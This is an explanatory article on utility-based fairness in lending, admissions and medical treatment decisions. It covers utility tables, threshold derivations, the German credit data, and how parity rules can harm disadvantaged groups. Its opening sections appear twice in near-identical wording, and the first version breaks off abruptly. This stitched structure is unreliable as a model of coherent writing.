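# Fairness measured by utility in accept-or-reject decisions

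## What does it mean to give a decision a utility?

Banks, colleges, hospitals and public agencies often have to accept or reject people before they know the fact they care about most. A bank wants to lend to applicants who will repay, but it learns who repays only after it has lent the money. Since about 2016, researchers in algorithmic fairness have written a large literature on decisions like this, partly because software now makes or informs many of them, and partly because they tend to affect social groups unequally. Most of these researchers compare rates between groups, either how often a bank accepts members of each group or how often its decisions about them are wrong.

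A smaller line of work starts with what a decision is worth to the person it affects. A borrower who pays off a loan has usually gained from it, while a borrower who defaults ends up with debt and a damaged credit record. Counting acceptances doesn't distinguish these borrowers, since the bank accepted both. Writers who take the utility-based view assign each outcome a utility, which is a number for its worth to the person, average the utilities over each group, and ask whether the pattern of averages is just.

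### Four outcomes

A lender can accept or reject a loan application. The applicant is in either a good state, in which she would repay the loan, or a bad state, in which she would default, and the lender cannot see which. The four possible outcomes are therefore accept-good, accept-bad, reject-good and reject-bad. For a rejected applicant, the state describes what would have happened if she had received the loan, and the lender hardly ever finds it out.

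The same grid applies to a college deciding whether to admit students who may graduate or drop out, or a hospital deciding whether to give a drug to patients who may suffer serious side effects. In each case, a decision-maker (the lender, the college, or the hospital) accepts or rejects a person, called the decision subject.

A utility is a number attached to an outcome. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Briggs, 2014) defines it as a measure of how much someone prefers that outcome to the alternatives, or how much the outcome is preferable to the alternatives. The two can differ, because people sometimes want loans that will ruin them. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines the subject's utility by what people have objective reasons to desire. It counts only what the decision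 adds or takes away, not how well off the person was to begin with.

Their own example is a loan. An applicant who gets the loan and repays it receives a utility of +10, since she can carry out her plans. One who gets it and defaults receives −5, because of the debt. If the bank rejects an applicant who would have repaid, she receives −1, because she must spend time applying to another bank, which will probably say yes. If it rejects one who would have defaulted, she receives 0, on the grounds that she has missed nothing.

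These numbers have no unit, and only the relative sizes of the differences between them matter. Dividing all four by ten, or adding five to each, would not change whether groups come out equal. A default at −5 therefore means that defaulting is half as bad as repaying is good, when both are compared with rejecting an applicant who would have defaulted.

Assigning a value to a rejection is harder than it seems. Hertweck and colleagues give a rejected good applicant a slightly lower utility than a rejected bad one. In *When fairness metrics fail*, Fadina and Schmidt (2024) suggest that the reverse may hold for university admission, because someone able to finish a degree probably also has better prospects in other careers. I do not think these are rival findings about rejection.

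## What does it mean to give a decision a utility?

Banks, colleges, hospitals and public agencies often have to accept or reject people before they know the fact they most care about. A bank wants to lend to applicants who will repay, but it learns who repays only after lending the money. Since about 2016, researchers in algorithmic fairness have written extensively about such decisions, partly because software now makes or informs so many of them, and partly because they tend to affect social groups unequally. Most of these researchers compare rates, such as how often a bank accepts members of each group or how often its decisions about each group are wrong.

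A smaller line of work starts with what a decision is worth to the person accepted or rejected. A borrower who repays a loan has usually gained from it, while one who defaults ends up with debt and a damaged credit record. A count of acceptances doesn't distinguish between them, since the bank accepted both. Researchers who take the utility-based view assign each outcome a utility, a number for its worth to the person, average these numbers over each group, and ask whether the pattern of averages is just.

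### Four outcomes

A lender can accept or reject a loan application. The applicant is in either a good state, in which she would repay the loan, or a bad state, in which she would default, and the lender cannot see which. Two decisions and two states give four possible outcomes: accept-good, accept-bad, reject-good and reject-bad. If the lender rejects the applicant, her state is a fact about what would have happened had she received the loan, and the lender hardly ever learns it.

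The same grid applies to a college that admits students who may graduate or drop out, or a hospital that gives a drug to patients who may or may not suffer serious side effects. In each case, a decision-maker (the lender, the college or the hospital) accepts or rejects a person, called the decision subject.

A utility is a number attached to an outcome. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Briggs, 2014) defines it as a measure of how far the outcome is preferred, or preferable, to the alternatives. These can differ, because people sometimes want loans that will ruin them. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, 2022) accordingly defines the decision subject's utility by what people have objective reasons to desire. This utility includes only what the decision adds or takes away, not how well off the person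 was beforehand.

Their example is a loan. An applicant who repays the loan receives +10, since she can carry out her plans. One who defaults receives −5, for the debt. A rejected applicant who would have repaid receives −1, because she has to spend time applying elsewhere, presumably with success. A rejected applicant who would have defaulted receives 0, on the grounds that she has missed nothing. Only the relative sizes of the differences between these numbers matter. Dividing all four by ten, or adding five to each, would not change whether two groups have equal averages. With the last applicant's 0 as the baseline, the −5 means that a default is half as bad as a repaid loan is good.

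The utility of a rejection depends on the baseline. In their loan example, Hertweck and colleagues measure the change that a rejection causes, and they give a rejected good applicant slightly lower utility than a rejected bad one. For university admission, *When fairness metrics fail* (Fadina and Schmidt, 2024) instead considers the life that the rejected person goes on to lead. Someone able to finish a degree probably has better prospects in other careers too, so a rejected good applicant may have higher utility than a rejected bad one.

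### Expected utility

The lender has to act before it knows the state, so it chooses a decision without knowing which of two outcomes will follow. The decision's expected utility is the average utility of those outcomes, found by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results.

The probability in question is the success probability, p: the probability, given what the decision-maker knows about a person, that this person is in the good state. Write u_AG, u_AB, u_RG and u_RB for the subject's utilities in the four outcomes. Accepting someone is then worth

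p × u_AG + (1 − p) × u_AB

to that person, and rejecting her is worth

p × u_RG + (1 − p) × u_RB.

In *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026), a success probability p of 0.7 means that 70% of all people with the same recorded features are in the good state. Two applicants with matching files therefore have the same p, even if one will repay and the other will not. A group's base rate is the share of its members who are in the good state. If the success probabilities are accurate, the base rate is their average over the group's members.

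Expected utility is the prevailing theory of rational choice, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a survey of rival theories, lists incommensurable goods and risk-aversion among the main challenges to it. Both arise with loans, since a home and a clean credit record may not be measurable on one scale, and a cautious applicant may give the risk of default more weight than expected utility allows. Hertweck and colleagues, like the others who model fairness in this way, still use expected utility.

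### Why the lender needs its own table

The lender has a stake in the decision too. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) kept the two sides separate in an early lending model, where the bank makes a profit or a loss and the borrower's credit score goes up or down. Repayment helps both parties and default hurts both, but in different proportions, so each party needs its own utilities. Here are the utilities of a fictional lender and its applicants, with v for the lender's side.

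| Outcome | What happens | Applicant | Lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept-good | Loan, repaid | u_AG = 10 | v_AG = 2 |
| Accept-bad | Loan, default | u_AB = −8 | v_AB = −3 |
| Reject-good | No loan, would have repaid | u_RG = 0 | v_RG = 0 |
| Reject-bad | No loan, would have defaulted | u_RB = 0 | v_RB = 0 |

Setting the utility of rejection to zero follows Liu and colleagues, who note that a refusal can lower a credit score, though only slightly compared with a default.

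An applicant with p = 1/2 gains on average from a loan, which is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−8) = 1 to her. The same loan is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × (−3) = −0.5 to the lender, which will turn her down because, with these numbers, it profits on average only from applicants whose p is above 0.6. Both parties prefer repayment to default, but they still disagree about this loan. Hertweck and colleagues describe a stricter lender than the one in the table. Their bank earns 10% interest and loses the whole sum when a borrower defaults, so one default cancels the interest on ten repaid loans of the same size.

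In other settings the two tables can even rank the outcomes differently. Wilms and Heitz require that v_AG exceed v_RG and that v_RB exceed v_AB in the decision-maker's table, so a decision-maker who knew the state would accept the good and reject the bad. They place no such conditions on the subject's table. A defendant awaiting trial, for instance, is better off at home than in jail whether or not he would commit another crime, while the court wants to release only those who would not.

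Anyone who judges a decision system by its accuracy is already using a utility table, usually without noticing. Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) point out in *First-See-Then-Design* that maximizing utility means maximizing accuracy if every correct decision is worth 1 and every mistake 0. A lender with the table above would not value its decisions that way, since rejecting a good customer costs it 2 and a default costs it 3.

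The table simplifies by giving every applicant the same four utilities, although a default may ruin one family and only inconvenience another. Fadina and Schmidt treat such numbers as common benchmarks for judging fairness between groups, and say they do not mean that everyone experiences an outcome in the same way.

### Four rules that compare rates

The familiar fairness rules need no utilities. Statistical parity, often called demographic parity, requires the decision-maker to accept the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires equal acceptance rates across groups among people in the good state. Equalized odds also requires this among people in the bad state. Predictive parity requires that people in the good state make up the same share of those accepted from each group.

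The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts how a dispute over criminal justice made these rules prominent. Many US courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Such unequal error rates violate equalized odds. Defenders of COMPAS pointed out that black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, which is a form of predictive parity. Researchers soon proved that an imperfect tool cannot satisfy both rules when the groups have different base rates.

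All four rules concern who receives which decision and who turns out to be in which state. In *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023) object that none of the rules accounts for how the decisions affect people. They argue that a bank that adopts equal opportunity for men and women assumes a loan benefits every recipient equally and ignores what happens to those who default.

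### Two groups of a hundred applicants

Suppose the fictional lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups. It knows each applicant's success probability and accepts everyone above 0.6, regardless of group.

| Group | Success probability | Applicants | Would repay | Would default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64/68 (about 0.94) | 68 | 64 | 4 | Accept |
| 1 | 1/2 | 32 | 16 | 16 | Reject |
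| 2 | 0.8 | 50 | 40 | 10 | Accept |
| 2 | 1/3 | 18 | 6 | 12 | Reject |
| 2 | 1/8 | 32 | 4 | 28 | Reject |

Group 1 contains 80 people who would repay and 20 who would default, so its base rate is 80%. Group 2 contains 50 of each, so its base rate is 50%.

Equalized odds holds exactly. The lender accepts 80% of the good applicants in each group (64 of 80 in group 1 and 40 of 50 in group 2) and 20% of the bad applicants in each group (4 of 20 in group 1 and 10 of 50 in group 2). Equal opportunity also holds, since it is the half of equalized odds that concerns good applicants. Statistical parity fails because the lender accepts 68% of group 1 and 50% of group 2. Predictive parity also fails, as the proof about differing base rates implies, because 94% of the accepted applicants in group 1 repay and only 80% of those in group 2 do.

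The applicants' utilities look like this. Rejected applicants contribute nothing to the sum, so only the loans count:

Group 1: (64 × 10 + 4 × (−8)) / 100 = 6.08

Group 2: (40 × 10 + 10 × (−8)) / 100 = 3.20

The difference of 2.88 is the utility gap, on a scale where a repaid loan is worth 10. Most of it, 2.40, comes from the 24 fewer repaid loans in group 2. The remaining 0.48 comes from the six additional defaults, which would have counted as benefits if we had only counted acceptances. The lender also earns more from group 1, at 1.16 per applicant compared with 0.50 in group 2.

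Gupta and colleagues warn that equal acceptance rates among good applicants do not guarantee comparable benefits when the same outcome is worth more to some people or groups than to others. In the example, everyone has the same utility table, but the groups still differ in average utility because their base rates differ. In either group, a good applicant can expect 0.8 × 10 = 8 and a bad applicant 0.2 × (−8) = −1.6, but Group 1 has a higher proportion of good applicants.

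The lender can therefore say that it applied the same cut-off to everyone and that, among people who would repay, group membership did not affect the chance of a loan. A member of group 2 can reply that people in her group benefit, on average, about half as much from this lender as people in the other group. She might add that past injustices may have contributed to her group's low base rate. These arguments leave open whether the gap is unfair.

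## How do utilities decide whom to accept?

The fictional lender rejects everyone whose success probability is below 0.6. This acceptance threshold follows from the four numbers in the lender's column of the utility table, assuming that the lender should choose whichever decision has the higher expected utility. The argument for that assumption comes from economics and also explains what the numbers in the table mean.

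### Numbers from preferences

A traveller may prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This ranking doesn't show whether she likes Bangkok almost as much as Cardiff or only slightly more than Amsterdam. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician von Neumann and the economist Morgenstern used gambles to measure such differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with these three cities. The traveller chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is varied until she has no preference. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75, which is also the expected utility of the lottery.

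This seems to assume what it should prove, since it values the lottery at its average. Von Neumann and Morgenstern got round the problem by starting from conditions, or axioms, that concern preferences alone. The modern version has four:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
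- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she doesn't mind having B in place of A as a prize in a lottery that is otherwise the same.

Anyone whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as though she gave each outcome a utility and picked the option with the highest expected utility. She doesn't need to calculate anything, because the utilities are a summary of her preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate".

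The preferences determine the utilities except for the scale's zero and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok becomes 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. So only the relative sizes of the differences matter in a utility table.

The probabilities in a lottery are known, but a lender has only its own opinion about whether an applicant will repay. The statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to such cases in 1954. He described each option by its outcome in every possible state of the world, like a row of a decision table. As *Decision Theory* recounts, he proved that preferences meeting six axioms determine the agent's probabilities as well as her utilities, though the zero and unit of utility are again arbitrary. The idea is that people's bets reveal their beliefs. Someone who would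 rather have a prize depend on Ann repaying than on Bob repaying must think Ann is more likely to repay.

Savage's axioms are plausible only if the agent's choice doesn't affect the probabilities of the states. A smoker deciding whether to quit can't use "I live to eighty" as a state, because quitting makes it more likely. She has to use something like how her body tends to react to smoke. In lending, the good state is similarly that the applicant *would* repay if she got the loan, which doesn't depend on what the lender decides.

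The most famous objection to the axioms concerns independence. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No utilities fit both choices, because the first implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0), and the second implies that it is smaller. The economist Maurice Allais introduced this kind of example in the early 1950s, and decision theorists still disagree about whether people should change their choices or the axiom should be rejected. This problem is probably more serious for an applicant, who may take out one large loan in a decade, than for a bank that makes thousands.

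Ordinary caution about money, by contrast, is consistent with the theory. According to *The Secret Life of Numbers* (2006), most people would rather have $98 in cash than an even chance of $70 or $130, although the gamble pays $100 on average. Economists call this preference risk aversion. It makes sense if each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. If the utility of a sum is its square root, for example, the cash has a utility of 9.90 and the gamble has an average utility of (8.37 + 11.40) / 2 = 9.88. The idea that utility differs from money goes back at least to 1738, when Bernoulli observed in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* that a poor man generally gets more utility than a rich man from an equal gain.

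### Deriving the threshold

The lender should accept an applicant when accepting has at least as high an expected utility for it as rejecting:

p × v_AG + (1 − p) × v_AB ≥ p × v_RG + (1 − p) × v_RB.

Putting the terms with p on one side and those with 1 − p on the other gives

p × (v_AG − v_RG) ≥ (1 − p) × (v_RB − v_AB).

The first bracket is what the lender gains by accepting a good applicant when it could have rejected her. The second is what it loses by accepting a bad one. Multiplying out the right-hand side and collecting the terms in p, the lender should accept when

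p ≥ (v_RB − v_AB) / [(v_RB − v_AB) + (v_AG − v_RG)].

The threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. For the fictional lender, the loss is 0 − (−3) = 3 and the gain is 2 − 0 = 2, so the threshold is 3/5, or 0.6. At exactly 0.6, accepting and rejecting are equally good.

The derivation holds only if the loss and the gain are both positive. If the lender did better by rejecting even the applicants who would repay, it should reject everyone, whatever their probability of repaying.

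Both differences in the formula are between accepting and rejecting in the same state, so neither compares a good applicant with a bad one. Suppose the lender values good applicants whether or not it lends to them, which adds 5 to both v_AG and v_RG. The gain is still 2 (7 − 5), so the threshold stays at 0.6. But the lender's average utility rises by 0.8 × 5 = 4 in group 1 and by 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 in group 2. Comparing average utilities between groups therefore requires knowing how much the lender values good applicants regardless of its decision. The lender can ignore this when choosing whom to accept.

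If the lender cared only about accuracy, it would count both errors equally, which puts the threshold at 1/2. Group 1 has 32 applicants whose success probability is exactly 1/2. If the lender rejects them all, it makes 16 mistakes, because 16 would have repaid. If it accepts them all, it also makes 16 mistakes, because 16 default. The two policies are equally accurate, but accepting them all leaves the lender worse off by 16 × 3 − 16 × 2 = 16.

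### The same formula in software and medicine

The computer scientist Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this threshold for programs that sort cases into two classes. Standard learning algorithms aim at accuracy, so in effect they use a threshold of 0.5 regardless of how much harm each kind of mistake does. One remedy is to change the mix of cases the program learns from. Under Elkan's theorem, the fictional lender would count each past default 1.5 times, the ratio of its loss on a default to its gain on a repaid loan. But Elkan found that this reweighting has little effect on some common methods, and recommended estimating the probabilities first and then applying the threshold.

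This also makes it easy to use a different threshold for each case. In Elkan's example of credit card payments, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a payment earns the bank 2% of its value if it is legitimate and loses all of it if it is fraudulent. By the formula, the bank should approve a $20 payment if it is at least 66% likely to be legitimate, but a $1,000 payment only if it is at least 96% likely, so it should refuse some payments that are probably legitimate.

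Elkan also criticized the costs that accompany a much-used set of German credit data. The costs are 5 for accepting a defaulter, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. But a refusal has the same effect on the bank's cash whatever the applicant would have done, so both refusals should have the same entry. Suppose the bank has one customer of each of the four kinds. It gains 1 on the repaid loan and loses 5 on the default, for a net loss of 4. With four repaid loans it would gain 4, which is 8 better, but the published costs are 6 and 0, a difference of only 6. The error makes the totals wrong but doesn't change which applicants the bank should accept. It shifts both entries for good applicants by the same amount, so the threshold is still 5/6.

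Doctors reached the formula earlier. They often have to treat patients, or leave them untreated, before they know who has the disease, and the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out a rule for this in the 1970s. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate it. Let B be the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H the net harm of treating one who doesn't. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above

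1 / (1 + B/H).

Multiplying the top and bottom by H turns this into H / (H + B), the loss over the loss plus the gain. Having the disease is the "good state" here because that is when treatment helps. The doctor should treat at any probability above 10% if the benefit is nine times the harm, but only above 90% if the harm is nine times the benefit. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* illustrates the two extremes with malaria, which doctors may treat even when it isn't very probable, and chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion, for which they want near certainty.

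A doctor can often order a test before deciding whether to treat a patient. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) therefore uses two cut-offs instead of one. The doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower cut-off, treats at once if it is above the upper one, and tests if it is in between. A lender could similarly ask applicants near its cut-off for more documents.

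The medical rule has had less influence on practice than its simplicity would suggest. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that its thresholds tend to look implausible compared with those doctors use. They attribute this partly to double counting. For some conditions, such as a recurring blood clot, the disease *is* the event that treatment should prevent, so the risk of that event enters both the probability and the utilities. They propose treating the patient's predisposition as certain and asking how high the risk of the event has to be to justify treatment. Suppose a drug causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of recurrences, and that a bleed is as bad as a clot. The drug is worth taking if the risk of recurrence is above 0.02 / 0.8 = 2.5%. Lenders can make the same mistake, so the −3 for a default has to measure the loss from a default that happens, with no discount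 for the chance that it won't.

A doctor's utilities describe the patient's own health, so the threshold is also the point at which treatment becomes worthwhile for the patient. A lender's threshold, by contrast, may differ from its applicants' break-even probability, above which the loan is good for them.

### What a fixed cut-off cost on German loans

In *The Construction of Empirical Credit Scoring Rules Based on Maximization Principles*, the econometricians Lieli and White apply the theory to real borrowers, with the same four outcomes. Their lender puts any money it doesn't lend into government bonds, so they measure profit relative to the bonds, which makes the profit from a refusal zero. The lender earns the difference between the loan's interest and the bonds' interest when a loan is repaid. If the borrower defaults, the lender recovers only part of the principal, and only at the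 end of the term.

The threshold depends on the contract because the gain and the loss do. Lieli and White assume an interest rate ten percentage points above the bond yield, and a recovery rate that falls from 95% on the smallest loans to 50% on the largest. Under these assumptions, a lender who makes a one-year loan of under 1,000 Deutschmarks (DM) gains about 4.8% of the sum if the borrower repays and loses about 13% if the borrower defaults, so the threshold is 0.73. For a one-year loan of over DM 9,000, the loss is about 54% and the threshold is 0.92. But they write that lenders customarily applied one threshold to everybody, often chosen by a rule of thumb such as one half.

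A cautious lender can use the same rule. If a default would endanger its business, the fictional lender might assign a default a utility of −4 instead of −3, the value based on money alone. This would raise the threshold to 4/6, or about 0.67.

The data came from 1,000 customers who had loans with a German bank in the early 1980s, 300 of whom defaulted. Lieli and White estimated three decision rules on 600 randomly chosen customers, tested them on the other 400, and repeated this 250 times with new splits. They set the fixed cut-off so that it would accept as many of the 600 as the varying cut-off did with the same probability estimates. The fixed cut-off averaged 0.785. The average results for the test customers were as follows.

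| Rule | Accepted | Repaid, among those accepted | Profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard estimates, fixed cut-off | 44.7% | 87.5% | −DM 4.30 |
| Standard estimates, varying cut-off | 44.5% | 86.9% | DM 9.41 |
| Profit-based estimates, varying cut-off | 45.4% | 85.7% | DM 16.12 |

The fixed cut-off did worse than government bonds, even though the lender accepted almost the same share of applicants and slightly more of its borrowers repaid. Its defaults must have been more expensive. The most profitable rule had the lowest repayment rate of the three.

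The third rule does better because of how it estimates the probabilities. Standard methods are designed to fit them well for all applicants, but the lender only needs to know whether each applicant's probability is above or below her cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.8, an estimate of 0.95 for someone whose true probability is 0.99 still leads to the right decision. Lieli and White therefore chose the estimates that would have earned the most on past loans. The advantage disappears in large samples if the standard model is exactly right, which they think is rare.

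They rightly offer this as an illustration. They chose the falling recovery rates partly to bring out the effect of a varying cut-off, and the data don't include interest rates. Every customer had already passed some bank's selection, so the results may not carry over to new applicants. The table is evidence that a fixed cut-off can be expensive when losses vary this much, but weaker evidence of how much any German bank was losing.

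### One threshold for every group?

Group membership affects the formula only if the lender's gains or losses depend on it. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) study pretrial detention, counting every prevented violent crime as the same gain and every detention as the same loss. They prove that a court maximizes its utility by applying a single risk threshold to all defendants, whatever their race, while the best way to satisfy a rule like statistical parity generally requires a separate threshold for each race. They regard the single threshold as one important form of equality. However, the single threshold depends on the losses being equal. Lieli and White's lender, for example, is indifferent to who its applicants are but still holds people who want large loans to a higher standard.

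A lender can also deliberately lower the threshold for a disadvantaged group. Lieli and White suggest adding a premium to the lender's utility for each loan to a member of the group, whether or not the loan is repaid. If the fictional lender added 1.5 for group 2, its gain from a repaid loan in that group would rise from 2 to 3.5, its loss from a default would fall from 3 to 1.5, and its threshold would drop to 1.5/5 = 0.3. It would then accept another 18 people, each with a one-in-three chance of repaying, though loans they probably won't repay may not help them. Lieli and White consider such a premium legal in the United States as a special credit program, as long as the lender doesn't also use group membership to predict repayment. They leave its size open but suggest that in theory it should reflect what the lender can expect to pay if it breaks the law by rejecting too many members of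 a protected group, so even this premium would measure the lender's own interests.

### Whose utility counts?

The threshold formula doesn't include the applicants' utilities. If u_AB were −80 instead of −8, because a default would ruin the borrower, the lender would still accept the same people. Expected utility theory describes how one agent should choose, given what that agent values. A lender that cares about its applicants will reflect their welfare in its own four utilities, but a lender can satisfy the axioms without caring. A chart of disciplines in *Decision Theory in Medicine* (1978) lists decision theory under choices by individuals, and welfare economics and moral philosophy under choices by groups.

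Choosing the option with the largest sum of everyone's expected utilities would also go beyond the theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern stress that their utilities belong to one person and imply nothing about how different people compare. *Decision Theory* points out that two travellers might make identical choices among all possible lotteries, even if the destinations range from a living hell to a dream come true for one of them and only from bad to quite bad for the other. Bernoulli's remark about the poor man and the rich man therefore needs some basis other than their choices among gambles.

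Even a common scale would not settle how to share the gains. If the units were comparable, a loan to an applicant with p = 1/2 would do twice as much good as harm, but a lender that maximizes its own expected utility would still refuse it. The axioms also give the lender no reason to care that one group of applicants has an average utility of 6.08 and the other 3.20.

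## When does being accepted make someone worse off?

The fictional lender refuses some loans that would be good for the applicant, but an applicant with a small enough chance of repaying is better off without a loan, because she would probably default. At her break-even probability of repaying, a loan and a refusal are equally good for her. The lender's threshold formula gives this probability if her utilities replace the lender's.

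### The break-even probability

Acceptance is at least as good for the applicant as rejection when

p ≥ (u_RB − u_AB) / [(u_RB − u_AB) + (u_AG − u_RG)].

The applicant loses u_RB − u_AB if she gets the loan and defaults, and gains u_AG − u_RG if she gets it and repays. In the running example these are 8 and 10, so her break-even probability of repayment is 8/(8 + 10), or about 0.44. As with the lender's threshold, a break-even probability exists only if both differences are positive. The defendant awaiting trial has none, since release is better for him in either state.

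The lender's threshold is 0.6, so the two numbers divide applicants into three zones.

| Success probability | Applicant | Lender | Applicants in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.6 | Gains | Gains | 68 in group 1, 50 in group 2 |
| 0.44 to 0.6 | Gains | Loses | 32 in group 1 |
| Below 0.44 | Loses | Loses | 50 in group 2 |

The lender and the applicant disagree only in the middle zone, and everyone there belongs to group 1. The 50 people the lender rejects in group 2 would lose from a loan on average. The average loss is 2 for those with a one-in-three chance of repaying and 5.75 for those with a one-in-eight chance. Ten of the 50 would have repaid, and each of them misses out on a loan worth 10, but the lender cannot identify them.

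The middle zone disappears if the lender's costs are used as the applicants' utilities. *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities* (2021) comes close to doing this with the German credit costs that Elkan criticized, reading them as how much worse a default is for an applicant than a wrongful refusal. The applicant's break-even probability would then be 5/6, the same as the bank's threshold, and no applicant could want a loan that the bank's own costs justified refusing.

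### Raising group 2's acceptance rate

Suppose a regulator requires statistical parity, and the lender raises its acceptance rate for group 2 from 50% to group 1's 68%. It accepts the best applicants it had rejected, the 18 people with a 1/3 chance of repaying. Six of them repay and gain 60 in total, while twelve default and lose 96. Group 2's total utility falls from 320 to 284, and its average from 3.20 to 2.84. Group 1's average stays at 6.08, so the gap in average utility grows from 2.88 to 3.24.

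The lender could instead have rejected 18 more people from group 1, but these applicants nearly always repay, so it would have lost about 31 in profit. The extra loans to group 2 cost it 24, so a lender that wants to comply as cheaply as possible will make the harmful loans.

This depends on the size of the groups. If group 2 had 200 applicants in the same proportions, parity at 68% would require 36 extra loans and cost the lender 48. The lender would do better to turn away 18 good prospects from group 1. This is levelling down, since group 1 loses and nobody in group 2 gains. So a small disadvantaged group is more likely than a large one to receive loans that harm it.

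### A drug that harms some patients

Baumann and colleagues use an imaginary cancer drug to make a similar objection to statistical parity. The drug cures everyone who takes it, but some patients develop side effects that need further treatment and greatly reduce their quality of life for a year. The good state is having no serious side effects. Utility is counted in disability-adjusted life years, a standard measure of disease in which −1 is the loss of one year of full health. A treated patient has a utility of 0 without side effects and −0.8 with them. An untreated patient has a utility of −0.4 in either state.

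Treatment therefore raises the utility of a patient without side effects from −0.4 to 0, a gain of 0.4, and lowers that of a patient with side effects from −0.4 to −0.8, a loss of 0.4. (The paper's text mistakenly gives the change from −0.4 to −0.8 for patients without side effects, though its break-even probability is correct.) The break-even probability of avoiding side effects is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.5. A patient with a 30% chance of avoiding them has an expected utility of 0.7 × (−0.8) = −0.56 with the drug, 0.16 lower than without treatment.

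The hospital treats patients whose chance of avoiding side effects is above 50%. Minority patients are more likely to suffer side effects, supposedly because the drug's trials recruited too narrow a range of people, so the hospital treats fewer of them. Equalizing treatment rates would make some patients worse off, though it may seem fair because a high risk of side effects doesn't make anyone less deserving of a cure. The hospital already treats every minority patient who can expect to benefit, so any it adds will have a chance below 50% of avoiding side effects and can expect to be worse off. If it also treats fewer majority patients to bring the rates together, those it turns away lose a treatment they could expect to benefit from.

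The example works because the hospital's threshold and the patients' break-even probability are both 0.5, so no patients fall between the two. Baumann and colleagues chose the hospital's threshold and justified it by the high cost of the treatments. But a hospital worried about costs could easily be stricter than its patients would like. If it treated only patients above 0.7, those between 0.5 and 0.7 would miss a drug that was good for them on average, and treating more minority patients by lowering their threshold would help them until it reached 0.5.

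### Credit scores after a loan

Liu and colleagues' lending model largely introduced this literature to the worry that fairness rules can hurt the people they are meant to protect. Repayment and default each change a borrower's credit score by a fixed amount, and the model calculates how a group's average score changes after one round of lending.

They plot this average against the share of the group that the bank accepts, starting with the best applicants, and call the result the outcome curve. The running example gives such a curve for group 2, with utilities instead of scores. It climbs from 0 to 3.20 as the lender accepts the first 50%, then falls to 2.84 at 68% and to 1.00 if the lender accepts everyone. The curve bends down because each additional applicant is less likely to repay than the ones before.

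Liu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm to a group. A policy does *active harm* if the group's average score falls, and *relative harm* if the average ends up lower than it would have under a profit-maximizing bank. In the running example, statistical parity does relative harm to group 2, but no acceptance rate could do active harm, because the group's average score would rise even if everyone received a loan.

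Their main assumption is that the bank is more cautious than its borrowers, so that any loan which is profitable on average also raises the borrower's score on average. They defend this by comparing the sum a bank can lose with the interest it can earn. The fictional lender meets the condition, since its loss from a default is 1.5 times its gain from a repaid loan, compared with 0.8 times for the applicant. Under this assumption, a bank that simply maximizes profit never does active harm. The fairness rules have no such guarantee:

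- Statistical parity and equal opportunity can both help the disadvantaged group, if they lead the bank to lend to it somewhat more than it otherwise would.
- Statistical parity does active harm if the group is a small enough part of the population and its average score would fall at the acceptance rate that the bank prefers for the other group. Equal opportunity can also make the bank lend too much.
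- Equal opportunity can even make the bank lend *less* to the disadvantaged group. This happens when an unconstrained bank accepts a smaller share of that group overall but a larger share of its good applicants, which requires a lot of inequality within the group.

Neither equal opportunity nor statistical parity is safer in general, because each helps the group in some populations where the other harms it.

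Liu and colleagues then ran simulations with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which range from 300 to 850. They compared white and black borrowers, who made up 82% and 18% of the simulated population. They counted borrowers as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the following 18 to 24 months. They assumed that a repaid loan adds 75 points to a score and a default removes 150. Under these assumptions, a loan lowers a borrower's score on average if the probability of repayment is below 150/225, or about 0.67.

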